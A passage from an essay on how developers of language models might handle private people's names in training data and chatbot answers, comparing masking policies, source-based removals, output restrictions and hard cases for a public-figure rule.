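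Some newspapers use categories too. According to Tofel, the Bangor Daily News will consider hiding a story from Google if it concerns a misdemeanour at least five years old or a felony at least ten years old, except in cases of serious violence. Software could apply limits like these if it could establish the date and the offence, but it would still miss what made a case exceptional. For example, a rule for old misdemeanours would have protected the Oregon educator whom the Oregonian's committee turned down.

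A developer would also have to choose whose categories to use. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, warn researchers against treating the law as a substitute for privacy norms, which vary between communities. Photographing a stranger on a train, for instance, may be legal and still violate that person's privacy. Applying German rules worldwide would hide names that American readers expect to see.

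But keeping every name that any outlet prints also imposes one country's practice, usually the most permissive. A developer could start with protections that many countries share, such as those for children and for complainants in sexual cases, and otherwise follow each source's decision about whether to name someone. A chatbot's answers can vary by country more than its training text can. It might withhold a suspect's name from users in the Netherlands and give it to users in the United States, though a Dutch user could avoid this by changing location.

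### Answers instead of training text

An observation by Brown and colleagues lends unexpected support to the view that developers should control answers and leave the training text alone. They note that people protect secrets by judging whether it is appropriate to tell a particular person, rather than by forgetting the secrets. A model that could make the same judgment might retain the information about the church roof but withhold it from the landlord. In 2022 Brown and colleagues thought this was beyond existing methods. Models have become far more capable since then, but a chatbot usually still can't determine whether its user is a landlord or a historian.

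American officials face the same problem when they release records. Under the 1989 ruling they can't consider who is asking or why, and the Department of Justice sums up the result as "disclosure to one is disclosure to all". A chatbot open to everyone could follow a similar rule and refuse to give anyone a private person's criminal history. This would block some good requests as well as bad ones.

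Unlike masking names in a corpus, controlling a model's answers can also cover names retrieved by search and false accusations generated by the model. But the information stays in the model. Binns and Edwards (2024) argue in *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* that filters and instructions added to a finished model will always be brittle, since a differently worded question may get past them. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026) reports that models of all sizes repeat personal information and urges developers to clean their pretraining text.

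Cleaning training data matters most for open models, because users can remove controls on the answers. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) removed text about biological threats from training data so that open models would lack that knowledge and users would find it hard to restore. Names are harder to handle this way, because one person's name may be in only a few documents and a user can supply a news story about him at any time. Still, a model that never learned of Tarrowby's conviction can't reveal it from memory, even if someone removes its safeguards.

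### Five policies

A developer who accepts some duty towards people in the news has several ways to carry it out.

| Policy | What it needs to work | Whom it protects | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask every name | Software that finds nearly every name in every language | Everyone in the text | The model loses much of history and public life |
| Mask everyone who is not a public figure | A current list that can tell namesakes apart | Most private people | Mistakes about who is public |
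| Mask private people only in reports of crime, illness or victimhood | Software that recognises such reports, plus the same list | People named beside the most damaging facts | Acquittals lose their names too, and passing mentions elsewhere survive |
| Keep each source's anonymisation and later removals up to date | Fresh copies of pages, or notices from publishers | People whom a newsroom or court chose to protect | Repeated checking, and uneven protection |
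| Leave the corpus alone and restrict answers | Controls that cover both the model's memory and live searches | People whom users ask about in the provider's own product | Useful answers lost, while the names stay in the model |

Masking every name avoids having to decide who counts as famous, but few people would want a general chatbot that couldn't answer questions about Napoleon. Masking makes more sense for a model with a narrow task, such as summarising documents that a user supplies. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (Ganesh, More and colleagues, 2026) recommends matching privacy protection to the particular use instead of looking for one method that suits everything. The paper is about what users type into chatbots, but its advice applies equally well to training data.

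Masking names only in reports of crime, illness or victimhood keeps more knowledge in the model. It is also closest in scope to the press codes, which don't require newspapers to withhold every name. *Deep Ignorance* gives an idea of how much computing power this might take. About 92% of its pretraining documents contained too few words from a list of suspicious terms to need further checks. A small classifier examined the rest, using an estimated 0.83% of the computing power that training took. Words about crime and illness are much more common than words about biological weapons, so the classifier would have to examine more documents, and the developer would still have to find and replace the names.

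Discarding these reports would be simpler. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government service for comparing chatbots, whose team takes this approach with users' conversations. The team leaves out every conversation in which software detects personal data, about 5% of the total, and people can use a public form to report anything the software missed. Leaving crime reports out of a corpus would remove the risk of accusing someone by putting an invented name beside a theft. But the model would learn less about how courts work, and the corpus would lose reports that clear people.

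Updating the corpus to match its sources makes the best use of editors' judgment. Before training each new model, the developer would fetch the current version of every news page and discard older ones. If a newspaper blocks crawlers, it could instead send a list of the web addresses where it has changed or deleted a story. The model would lose only what publishers chose to withhold. This policy wouldn't help Tarrowby unless his paper agreed to remove his name. It would also apply only to future training, like the opt-outs in *EngGPT2* (2026), which describes an Italian model.

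Binns and Edwards suggest that developers could also check the personal data in a corpus against requests from the people concerned. A list of these requests could grow long, since Google handled about 3 million delisting requests in the first five years after the *Google Spain* judgment. If the list contained only names, it would match everyone who shares those names. It would also reveal more than a list of web addresses, since anyone who obtained it would learn who wanted something forgotten.

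The simplest restrictions on a chatbot's answers can leave the person named unsatisfied. Alexander Hanff, a privacy advocate, found that ChatGPT was telling people he was dead. OpenAI appeared to respond by filtering his name, and Hanff then demanded that it delete the models and any training data containing his personal data. A better control would depend on the kind of claim as well as the name, so that the chatbot could describe Hanff's work without making up his death. The developers of Apertus have shown that a model can learn to reject some invented accusations, but it must be trained and tested in every language it supports.

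A provider can combine these policies. Restricting answers works well alongside following the sources' removals, which respects decisions editors already made, because it also covers people no editor considered. A developer who releases a model for anyone to modify has more reason to add masking for reports of crime and illness.

### Hard cases for a public-figure rule

Both policies that exempt public figures from masking require developers to decide who counts as one. Suppose the mayor of Tarrowby's town takes money from the church roof fund. If the mayor has no Wikipedia page, a rule like the one GPT-NL uses for Wikidata would mask the name, although voters need it. A rule based on the person's role would work better, since software can often recognise "mayor" in the text, but developers would have to decide which roles count. The editor of the Cleveland Plain Dealer has expressed doubts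 about the paper's own rule that police officers are public officials, according to Tofel.

The exception shouldn't cover everything about the mayor. The fraud is public business, but the mayor's home address and illnesses usually aren't. In *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout*, Ha, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) regard the exposure of such details as a particular risk for politicians, judges and executives. Their tool overwrites these details in a trained model when the person asks, and they report little effect on the model's other abilities. *PPU-Bench* (2026), a test of whether models can forget some facts about a person and keep others, sorts facts about public figures into basic, sensitive and ordinary ones. A corpus filter could similarly keep the mayor's name in text about the fraud but remove it from text about a diagnosis.

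Someone briefly in the news creates the opposite problem. Arve Hjalmar Holmen now appears in articles around the world, so software that counted mentions might treat him as a public figure. He has no public role that would justify keeping his private life in a corpus, but masking every mention would remove his name from the articles that clear him of a false accusation. It may be best to keep his name in those articles and mask it elsewhere, which requires software to recognise what each article is about. For other people in brief news stories, the developer could stop treating them as public figures after some years unless they seek attention again.

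Whether a corpus should name a whistleblower can change over time. Brian Hood was not a politician when he exposed the bribery, but he later became a mayor. If a developer went by his status when each article was published, the corpus would name him as mayor but might omit his name from reports of the scandal. If the developer went by his current status, the corpus would keep his name in the old reports, with the risk that a model would get his role wrong. German newspapers may name a victim who consents, and a developer could likewise let whistleblowers choose to keep their names in, but would need a way to reach them and check who they are.

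Readers should know when a reporter such as Hester Marlby has written a court report, but that doesn't make her private life their business. Putting her on the public-figure list would leave her name beside 500 crimes, while leaving her off would make the software mask it even in a story about a journalism prize. Removing only the bylines on crime reports would avoid this choice, though she might object that it takes away credit for her work.
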